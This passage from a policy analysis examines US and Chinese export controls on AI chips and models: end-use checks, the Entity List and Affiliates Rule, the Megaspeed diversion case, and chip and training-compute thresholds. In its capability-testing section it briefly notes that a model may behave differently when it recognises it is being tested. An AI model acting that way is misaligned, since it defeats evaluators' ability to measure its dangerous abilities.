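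Low distinguishability makes violations hard to detect. In the model above, a check then catches few misusers or flags many honest ones, so states need closer inspection. High integration makes inspection riskier for the inspected state, because an inspector looking at one thing also sees many others. A technology with low distinguishability and high integration falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where a useful inspection would reveal more than states are willing to show.

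Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets without becoming less dangerous. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in hardened silos and launched larger, liquid-fuelled space rockets from well-known sites. The United States could tell them apart from a distance, so it stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries reached agreements on missile numbers.

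Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses both depended on space systems. The Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban and that disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology is isolated from most other activities, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of it.

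Vaynman and Volpe apply the scheme to 24 weapons technologies, which yield 29 episodes because some changed category over time. They rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biological weapons have a treaty, and it has no verification procedure. These ratings are the researchers' own, and some look generous. Motor vehicles count as strong support because no agreement exists, but that is weak evidence of an obstacle if states never sought one. The summary of results mentions that states considered agreements on drones and cyber weapons, but it doesn't mention this for motor vehicles.

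They expect AI to fall in the dead zone because the signs of military use lie inside the software and because AI will spread through both armies and economies. This is an extrapolation, because AI is not among the 24 technologies and the selection rules exclude components such as microprocessors. Still, it fits well with how little inspectors can see in a data centre, which also holds the data of hundreds of other customers.

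The study is mainly about agreements, which need the other side's consent. Export controls are attractive in the dead zone because they don't need it. A government that cannot negotiate access to a rival's data centres can still decide what its own companies ship, but it has to base that decision on facts visible from outside. For technologies like AI, Vaynman and Volpe instead recommend rules on behaviour whose effects others can observe, though they concede that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. In the model, this means waiting for *L* to happen, which is tolerable for modest, repeated harms but a poor plan for a catastrophic one.

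### From an unfinished check to the Entity List

US law made the step from use to category explicit on 7 October 2022, the day BIS also announced its first broad controls on AI chips for China. The change concerned the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm because it could not satisfactorily complete an end-use check. According to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a check can fail because nobody can find the buyer at its address, the buyer cannot produce the goods, or its government does not schedule the visit. Listing has limited effects. Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions for the listed party, and they must get a written statement from it before making shipments that need no licence. The Entity List is stricter, since it can require a licence for every item under the regulations.

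Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, said that China's Ministry of Commerce had routinely constrained the checks while she was in government, sometimes allowing BIS officials only half a day for one (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). BIS responded to such constraints with deadlines, which Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* sets out. If a check is not completed within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS puts the party on the Unverified List. If the host government's continued lack of cooperation prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the party to the Entity List. For firms already on the Unverified List, the second period began on the day of the announcement and ended in early December.

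BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day and removed nine whose good faith it had verified. The additions included the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, the vaccine developer Wuhan Institute of Biological Products, three universities and an institute of mineral resources.

BIS extended the heading of the Entity List rule, which had covered parties "acting contrary" to US interests, to include those "at significant risk" of doing so. Under the new wording, this risk may arise from circumstances outside the party's control. If a firm obstructs an end-use check, the rule requires a link between the firm's conduct and the failure of the check, but if the government obstructs it, the government's sustained lack of cooperation is enough. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* likewise notes that the restrictions escalate whether the fault lies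 with the firm or with its government. A rule that began with the use of particular goods can thus restrict a named firm because of what a ministry in its country does.

Whether this is reasonable depends partly on why a government blocks checks. If it blocks them all, a seller learns nothing about a firm from a blocked visit, and the firm's probability of misuse stays at the group's rate. At 2% misuse and L = 100B, that rate is already above the limit, so a seller should refuse unless a visit clears the firm. If the government shields guilty firms more often, a blocked visit is evidence of misuse. Suppose it blocks 60% of visits to misusers and 20% of visits to honest firms. A firm whose visit is blocked then has a 5.8% chance of being a misuser, nearly three times the original rate. But Vaynman and Volpe's account of disclosure suggests that a government may also block visits for an innocent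 reason, because states do not like foreign officials walking through their advanced factories.

The policy also put pressure on the ministry, an effect the model leaves out. In December 2022 BIS head Estevez reported a "change in attitude" in Beijing about allowing checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). A law-firm alert, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, records that BIS later removed 27 parties from the Unverified List after verifying them. The removals are better evidence than the remark, because Estevez was assessing his own policy. They suggest that at least some honest firms had been on the list only because nobody could visit them. Checks in China still did not become routine, as BIS's backlog of open cases there shows.

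In November 2026 BIS applied similar pressure to whole countries. In its rule on remote access, BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. These would affect every company in the country.

### Guesses, evasion and substitutes

Nobody has the numbers this model requires. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) describes Schauer as defending generalisation with the example of insurers, who set driver premiums by group. But insurers see a great many accidents every year, while confirmed cases of chip misuse are few and the catastrophic harms that officials fear have not happened. Raising L from 10B to 1,000B lowers the limit from 9% to 0.1%, so a guess about harm can determine the decision before anyone has examined the buyer.

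The misuse rate is no easier to estimate. BIS would need about 2,300 checks on randomly chosen buyers to estimate a rate of about 1.5% to within half a percentage point at the usual 95% confidence level, and each check would have to determine correctly whether misuse had occurred. BIS completed fewer checks than that in fiscal year 2025, and its specialists chose cases that looked risky. The results can show that diversion happens, but not how often it happens among ordinary buyers in any country.

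Without such data, a rule-maker may choose a category because it is easy to see. Schauer distinguishes traits that predict behaviour from spurious ones such as star signs, and warns about traits that get attention mainly because they are visible. In the Harvard Gazette's example, airport staff might notice a young Middle Eastern passenger and overlook a northern European one who has just served a sentence for an explosives offence. The location of a company's headquarters may well predict military use better than chance, but being easy to find in a register is not evidence that it does.

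Misusers also adapt to the rule, which the model leaves out. Suppose half of the 18 misusers stopped by the country ban start buying through a company in another country. The ban then stops nine, still refuses 300 honest buyers and has a total loss of 11L + 300B. If the list works as well as before, L has to exceed about 300 times B for the ban to have the lower total loss, ten times the earlier threshold. If misusers also set up new companies and the list stops half as many as before, the threshold is about 60 times B. The case for a broad ban therefore depends heavily on how many misusers evade it compared with a list, and figures from before the rule took effect will overstate how well both work.

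The last difficulty is that a refused buyer does not simply go without. If a misuser can do a share *s* of the same harm with a substitute, refusal prevents only (1 − s) × L, and the limit becomes

p > B / (B + (1 − s) × L).

If L is 100B and the substitute is half as useful, the limit is just under 2%, so refusing the group with 2% misusers is only slightly better than selling to it. If the substitute is 80% as useful, the limit is 4.8% and selling is clearly better. The honest buyers also matter, because three hundred refused customers are a market for a rival supplier, and their orders help pay for the product that the misusers will later buy. A ban can therefore look right when a government adopts it and lose its justification as *s* rises. How fast that happens depends on how hard the item is to copy and on whether a delay of a few years is valuable in itself.

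## End-user lists

The arithmetic above assumed that the list was right about eight of its ten named firms. A real list's accuracy depends on the procedure for choosing names. The main American list, the Entity List, dates from 1997 and was originally meant to stop nuclear proliferation. In a 2008 rule, BIS widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal.

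### How a firm gets on the list and off it

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members come from the State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any of these agencies can propose a name. The committee normally votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, and a majority can add a firm. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and then to the President. The procedure gives the firm no hearing at this stage.

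BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets the legal test for listing a firm, though BIS cannot list US persons. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the firm has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. American courts also require "specific and articulable facts" for police to briefly stop someone in the street, a lower standard than the one for an arrest. The regulation's examples include supporting terrorists, supplying parts or finance for weapons, and obstructing an end-use check. They also include any conduct that "poses a risk of violating" the export rules, if the committee thinks reviewing the firm's purchases in advance would help prevent violations.

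Each entry states which items need a licence. For some firms, this means every item subject to the regulations, even EAR99 goods. The requirement applies when the listed firm is the buyer, the end user or an intermediate consignee, and licence exceptions are almost never available. Entries with certain footnotes also cover some foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Unlike the Treasury's blocking sanctions, a listing does not freeze the firm's money or stop Americans from buying its products.

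The entry also gives the policy for reviewing licence applications, such as case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, so one listed firm may have a much better chance of getting a licence than another.

To get off the list, a firm writes to the committee's chair and gives its reasons. BIS may remove a firm that has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. Removal takes a unanimous vote, which can make it much less likely than under majority rule. If four agencies voted and each independently had an 80% chance of favouring removal, at least three would favour it 82% of the time, but all four would do so only 41% of the time. The firm cannot use the regulations' appeals procedure to challenge the result. The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to BIS, so a firm can come off without asking.

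### When a listed firm owns another

For most of the list's history, a listing covered the named firm and any branch that was not legally distinct from it. A legally separate subsidiary could still buy unless BIS listed it too. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS explained that listed firms could set up new foreign companies to get around this, and that it repeatedly had to publish further rules to cover them.

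From 29 September 2025, the Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed firms. The Treasury had long used the same test for its sanctions.

In BIS's example, companies A and B are both on the list. A owns 35% of company C and B owns 15%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers C even though neither owner has a majority. C owns 50% of company D. Because the rule treats C like a listed company, it counts C's whole stake in D and covers D too. If A and B have different licence requirements, the stricter ones apply to both C and D, regardless of which owns more of C.

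The listed firms' economic share of D is only 50% × 50% = 25%. If D owned half of another company, E, the rule would also cover E, with a listed share of 12.5%. Under the test, then, a stake of 50% or more does not shrink as it passes down a chain. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, calls the Affiliates Rule essentially a "50% ownership flow-down rule". A company can also fall outside the test when a listed firm's economic share of it is above 50%. Davis Polk, another law firm, gives the example of a listed firm that owns 49% of one company and 40% of a second, while the first company owns the other 60% of the second. The listed firm's economic share of the second company is 49% × 60% + 40%, or about 69%. Under the Treasury's practice, the second company is still not covered, because the listed firm owns less than 50% of the first company and so the first company's stake is not counted. Davis Polk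 expects BIS to interpret its own rule the same way.

| Structure | Listed firms' economic share | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 35% of C, B owns 15% of C | 50% of C | Yes |
| The same, and C owns 50% of D | 25% of D | Yes |
| A owns 35% of C, B owns 14% of C, C owns 50% of D | 24.5% of D | No |
| Davis Polk's example | About 69% of the second company | Probably not |

Under BIS's Affiliates Rule, a listed firm that owns 50% of another company can take that company outside the rule by selling one percentage point to a friendly buyer. The rule is also based on ownership rather than control, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out, so a listed firm that owns 49% of a company and picks its directors does not trigger it. BIS does treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag, which requires the exporter to inquire further.

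After trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, when it had been in force for only six weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. In early December 2026 the old standard therefore still applied, although BIS had said in September 2025 that it was insufficient to protect national security. The 50% test was due to return in January unless BIS extended the suspension again.

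### The case for naming firms

Of the three designs, only a list requires the government to have a reason to restrict a particular firm. A performance limit applies to a hospital and a missile laboratory alike, and a country ban applies to both if they are in the same country. To list an organisation, officials need facts about it, and several agencies have to review them. Unlisted firms in the same city can keep buying.

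Lists also give firms a reason to behave well. A Chinese company cannot easily move its headquarters, but it can refuse a military contract or let inspectors in, and it has a financial reason to do so if this keeps it off the list. A country ban gives it no such incentive, because the ban applies however the company behaves.

Some firms do get off the list. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025), a Chinese-language news report, says that BIS removed one Chinese entity in November 2025 and that Arrow Electronics, a distributor of electronic parts, received BIS's approval to return to normal business within days. But a large distributor with American lawyers is probably better placed to win relief than a small Chinese laboratory. The committee that made the listing also decides on the request for removal, and the firm may not know what evidence it has to answer.

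Firms can also be listed for reasons other than their own conduct. "Significant risk" is a prediction, and under the 2022 policy on unfinished checks, a firm's own government can create that risk. An entry based on past diversion is much better evidence about a firm than one based on an unfinished check, but both appear in the same list, and exporters have to treat each entry according to its licence terms alone.

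In *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, argues more broadly that the Entity List suits physical goods but often fails to separate dangerous actors from legitimate ones in AI. He would classify models and hardware by risk and intended use. But lists are attractive because regulators lack reliable information about intended use, and his classification would depend on that information.

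### New names, middlemen and delay

Setting up a company takes days or weeks, while BIS needs evidence, a proposal, a vote and a published rule before it can list one. A new company also has no record of its own. The Affiliates Rule would help only if the listed owner kept a 50% stake and the exporter could see that stake. An owner can avoid both the old standard and the new one by putting the shares in a relative's name.

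BIS can also act against fronts by listing an address without naming a firm, for example when several listed companies share one. A licence requirement then applies to every company using that address. It can send an exporter an is-informed letter about a buyer it suspects of acting as a front for a listed firm. Both tools are faster than waiting for each new company to commit an offence. But address listings can catch innocent tenants of the same office-services firm, and BIS did not extend the 50% test to companies whose owners merely share such an address.

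A middleman may have no corporate tie to the final user. If an unlisted distributor buys servers and resells them to a listed laboratory, the laboratory is not a declared party to the first sale, so checking the declared parties against the list finds no match. The resale is illegal, but the first exporter is usually liable only if it had "knowledge" of the plan.

Delay in listing a firm makes both problems worse, because the firm can buy chips until the day it is listed. Chips keep working for years, so a buyer who expects to be listed has a strong reason to order early. A listing then stops the firm from replacing or adding chips, but the firm keeps the ones it already has.

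### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, shows how long a listing can take. Several governments and news organisations have published accounts of the case, some of which establish more than others.

In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the main steps of their investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and federal agents visited the company in Singapore and interviewed its then chief executive. The Justice Department then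 took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Singapore's separate inquiry began in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police looked for false declarations in the purchase of servers, which would break Singaporean law. They found insufficient evidence of an offence by Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, but concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role. The authorities barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open on 12 November 2026, according to *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026). Singapore had also asked for information on the American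 server maker Super Micro in 2025 and received little.

The evidence on the chips themselves comes mainly from the press. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of Malaysian trade records. In November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia, in figures it gave US officials, had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners by 50,000. Nvidia had said its inventory checks found everything in place, but two of the eight data-centre operators it claimed to have visited said they held no Megaspeed hardware.

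If these reports are right, even the manufacturer did not know how many of its chips one customer had. The reports do not show that the chips went to China. An import record for Malaysia shows that chips arrived there, and an inventory gap could come from poor records or from smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US authorities and hired an American law firm to count all its chips.

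On 10 November 2026 Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). The company made front pages two days later, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a relationship, reportedly with Megaspeed's former head. BIS filed the listing on 23 November. It requires a licence for everything under the regulations, with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state in the notice that any had taken place.

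About 17 months had passed since agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and at least 22 since Commerce opened its investigation. BIS relied on risk, so it did not have to wait for the criminal case to end. Officials may have wanted to avoid alerting suspects, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since the visit. The other designs did not make up for the delay, because until the remote-access rule of November 2026, advanced chips did not need a licence merely because they were going to Singapore or Malaysia.

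The listing names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One is Speedmatrix, which ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) describes as a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS had to find and name such subsidiaries itself, and a subsidiary set up the next day would not be on the list.

Criminal charges followed on 8 December. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced an indictment of Shuwei Shao, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang for conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia technology to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors had already charged Liaw and Chang in March 2026 in the Super Micro case, which involved alleged replica servers. Scripps News' *Chinese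 CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) identifies Shao as a Chinese electronics executive. Neither Megaspeed nor its former chief executive is among the three defendants. The indictment is considerably more specific about the suspected diversion than the listing was, but it remains an allegation until a court decides the case.

### Suppliers who go further than the list

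In the Megaspeed case, a list stopped too little. Lists can also stop too much, even if every name on them is right, because private companies decide how to respond to them.

In the New York Fed staff report *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani and colleagues (2024) examined what happened to American suppliers after the US government put their Chinese customers under export controls. Using the government's lists and data on which companies supply which others, they compared suppliers that had a newly listed customer with those that did not. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. The researchers found no evidence that the suppliers made up for this with new customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

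The affected suppliers' share prices also fell relative to what the researchers would otherwise have expected, a loss of about $130 billion in market value. Bank lending to the suppliers declined, as did their profits and employment. Some of this is the cost of losing a listed customer, which the government intended. The lost relationships with unlisted customers are the evidence that even a precise list affects companies it doesn't name.

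Suppliers have good reasons to go further than the law requires. They may not know whether an unlisted customer has ties to a listed one, or they may expect the government to list that customer next. For a small account, legal review may also cost more than the business is worth. But a record that a relationship ended does not by itself show which side ended it. Chinese customers that saw a competitor lose its American supplier had reason to look for other suppliers before they lost their own. The study also covers export controls in general, so the effect could be smaller for AI chips, which are in high demand and made by few companies.

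The arithmetic from the previous section gives an idea of how many honest firms suppliers could drop before a list did no better than selling to everyone. When a misuser did ten times as much harm as an honest sale did good, the list came out 78B ahead, so dropping another 78 honest firms would erase the gain. When misuse was 100 times as harmful as an honest sale was useful, suppliers would have to drop 798. Any misusers among the dropped firms would count in the list's favour, so an official who fears a catastrophe may even welcome nervous suppliers. But the list would then be working as a partial country ban, and would no longer spare everyone who isn't on it.

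### Ownership checks and white lists

The Affiliates Rule covers subsidiaries but makes it less clear which companies are restricted. BIS conceded that its public screening list would no longer name every restricted company. Exporters would have a duty to find out who owns their customers, and BIS could hold them liable for a forbidden sale even if they made an honest mistake. An exporter that knew a customer had a listed owner but could not establish the size of its stake would have to resolve the doubt, find a licence exception or apply for a licence. BIS expected the rule's suspension to save only 245 licence applications in a year, less than 1% of the roughly 30,500 it handled in 2025. The estimate of 245 excludes customers that exporters would check at their own expense and those they would drop without applying.

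Better screening software would reduce this cost. Commercial tools already trace ownership for companies that must follow the Treasury's 50% rule. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, expected many smaller exporters to need them too, but warned that no tool has complete ownership data. It asked whether BIS would punish an exporter whose software had missed a listed owner. If BIS promised not to, exporters would worry less, but they would also have an incentive to buy tools that find little.

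A white list instead names buyers the government has approved. Under the validated end-user programme, BIS vets a company in advance, and exporters can then send it specified items without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS opened the programme to data centres in 2024. Applicants have to supply the information for the vetting, which gives them a reason to open their records and premises. The programme also gives suppliers an official decision on foreign customers they might otherwise drop.

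The same committee runs the validated end-user list and the Entity List, with opposite voting rules. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve a validated end user and a majority to remove one. Adding a firm to the Entity List takes a majority, and removing it takes a unanimous vote. In both cases, disagreement among the agencies leaves the buyer under the stricter treatment. This makes sense if the main fear is rare, severe misuse, but it also means that few firms will be approved as validated end users. Those that are can lose the status without having done anything wrong. In August 2025, as part of a change in policy, BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from the Chinese plants of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix at the end of the year.

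A white list is also only as reliable as the checks behind it, and a data centre operator that was honest when BIS approved it can later take on a different customer. Companies keep their own approved lists, which can become outdated. Stanciuc reported in November 2026 that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, some 17 months after Nvidia had put it on the "no sell" list.

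## Capability thresholds

The Entity List did not restrict Megaspeed until officials added its name. A capability threshold depends on the item instead, and a chip's speed is the same whoever orders it. In US chip controls, measured speed determines which chips are covered, though the destination matters too.

Rule-makers have tried measuring how fast a chip calculates, how much computing went into training a model, and what a finished model can do in tests.

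### Total processing performance

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). The formula in control-list entry 3A090 is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because engineers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' data sheets usually include that factor, so an exporter multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

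Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and its score is the same, 624 × 8 = 4,992. Multiplying speed by bit length stops a seller from changing the score by quoting a different number format.

The first US limits, in October 2022, applied to a chip only if it reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 was slightly over the first limit and exactly at the second. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with the newer H100, whose Chinese version was the H800.

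In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and made a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that sellers could not avoid the limit with small, fast chips. A lower tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so neither test covered it.

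| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Link speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Caught in October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Caught in October 2022 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Under the October 2023 limits |

A capability threshold gives sellers a reason to build legal products just below it, which is fine if those products really are less dangerous. The A800 was a poor result by this standard, because it kept all of the A100's arithmetic performance. The H20 is harder to judge. A buyer would need almost seven of them to match the peak arithmetic performance of one H100, which makes training a large model much more expensive. But the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than the H100 does (about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35), and memory speed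 is often the bottleneck when a trained model generates text. BIS had limited arithmetic performance, which mattered most for training, at a time when running trained models was becoming a larger share of the work.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or link bandwidth, now needed a licence for export to China. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern about end use. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* had already described how the chip controls were extended to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

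The limits have also risen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the level that triggered the original restrictions.

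### Training compute

Models have no clock speed, so lawmakers usually count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training them. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. By this estimate, training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

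Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula uses only the active parameters, those used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet extra duties, such as testing the model, managing its risks, reporting serious incidents and securing it against theft. The Commission can exempt a model above the threshold if the provider persuades it that the model is harmless. It can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, based on criteria such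 as benchmark results and the number of business users.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and the larger developers must also publish a safety framework. Llama 3.1 falls between the European and Californian thresholds. Neither law stops anyone from buying or using a model. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, used the same 10^26 figure to control exports of model weights.

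A FLOP count leaves out bit length, which BIS includes in TPP, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. A developer who trains in a shorter format can perform more operations on the same hardware and so record a higher FLOP count.

### Tested ability

AI companies have mostly chosen triggers closer to the harm. Under the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted from 2023 onwards, a developer tests a model for specific dangerous abilities and adds safeguards if the model reaches a defined level. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what older tools could provide.

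Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a capability threshold works in practice. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The trial could not have supported a much firmer conclusion, because the groups were small and a good plan on paper is a long way from a working weapon.

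A capability test measures something important, but two competent teams may get different results from the same test. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or prompted it badly, and it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The result is also weak evidence of what users will achieve a year later with better software around the same model. The developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results, in which it has a commercial interest. Testing also cannot begin until there is a model to test, whereas a developer can calculate training compute before training starts.

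The US executive order of 2 June 2026 also relies on tested ability, but the government keeps its threshold classified. Developers cannot design a model to stay below a limit they do not know, as Nvidia designed chips to stay below the published limit of 4,800 TPP. Secrecy also avoids revealing which abilities the government finds most alarming. But a developer without access to the threshold cannot check its own model against it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two similar models alike. A classified threshold therefore gives up much of the predictability that Kaplow saw as the main advantage of a rule over a standard.

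### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 would require an export licence, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported earlier that industry participants had raised concerns about tighter controls during preparatory talks.

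China's draft AI export controls cover a large model that meets any one of three conditions: training compute of 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. The word "top-ranked" in the title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) refers to the third condition.

The three conditions can give very different answers. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

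6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is less than a tenth of the Chinese compute limit and slightly below the European one, but the model is still covered because of its size. If all 2 trillion parameters were active, training on the same data would require 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, forty times as much.

| Model | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
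|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Example, 50 billion active | 2 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Example, all active | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 556 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 FLOP. Sparse models are therefore likely to exceed the size limit before they reach 10^26 FLOP, and some Chinese models are already above the size limit. *仅靠模型突破成就不了AI大产业* (朱 and 姜, 2026) describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *从1.6万亿到5万亿* (兵哥事务所, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 2.4 trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion, but it is a self-published post and therefore weaker evidence.

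Total size is an odd thing to limit because it is a better measure of how much memory a server needs to hold the model than of what the model can do. At four bits per parameter, 2 trillion parameters take up a terabyte, which just fits on eight H200 chips. A developer could also stay under the limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia stopped at 2,368 TPP.

The ranking condition is harder to design around, and it does not go out of date, because the top ten changes as the field advances. But a developer may not know whether it needs a licence until its competitors have released their models, and the answer can depend on which ranking officials use. Ten models will also always meet the condition, regardless of how many are dangerous.

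For agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, the draft combines ability with purpose. According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which includes the ministry's answers to the press, the proposed ban covers high-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mentions a ban on the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Neither ban depends on performance alone. An agent's designed purpose is easier to establish than what a buyer will do with it, but a general-purpose agent that can run a power grid just as well as a purpose-built one may escape the ban.

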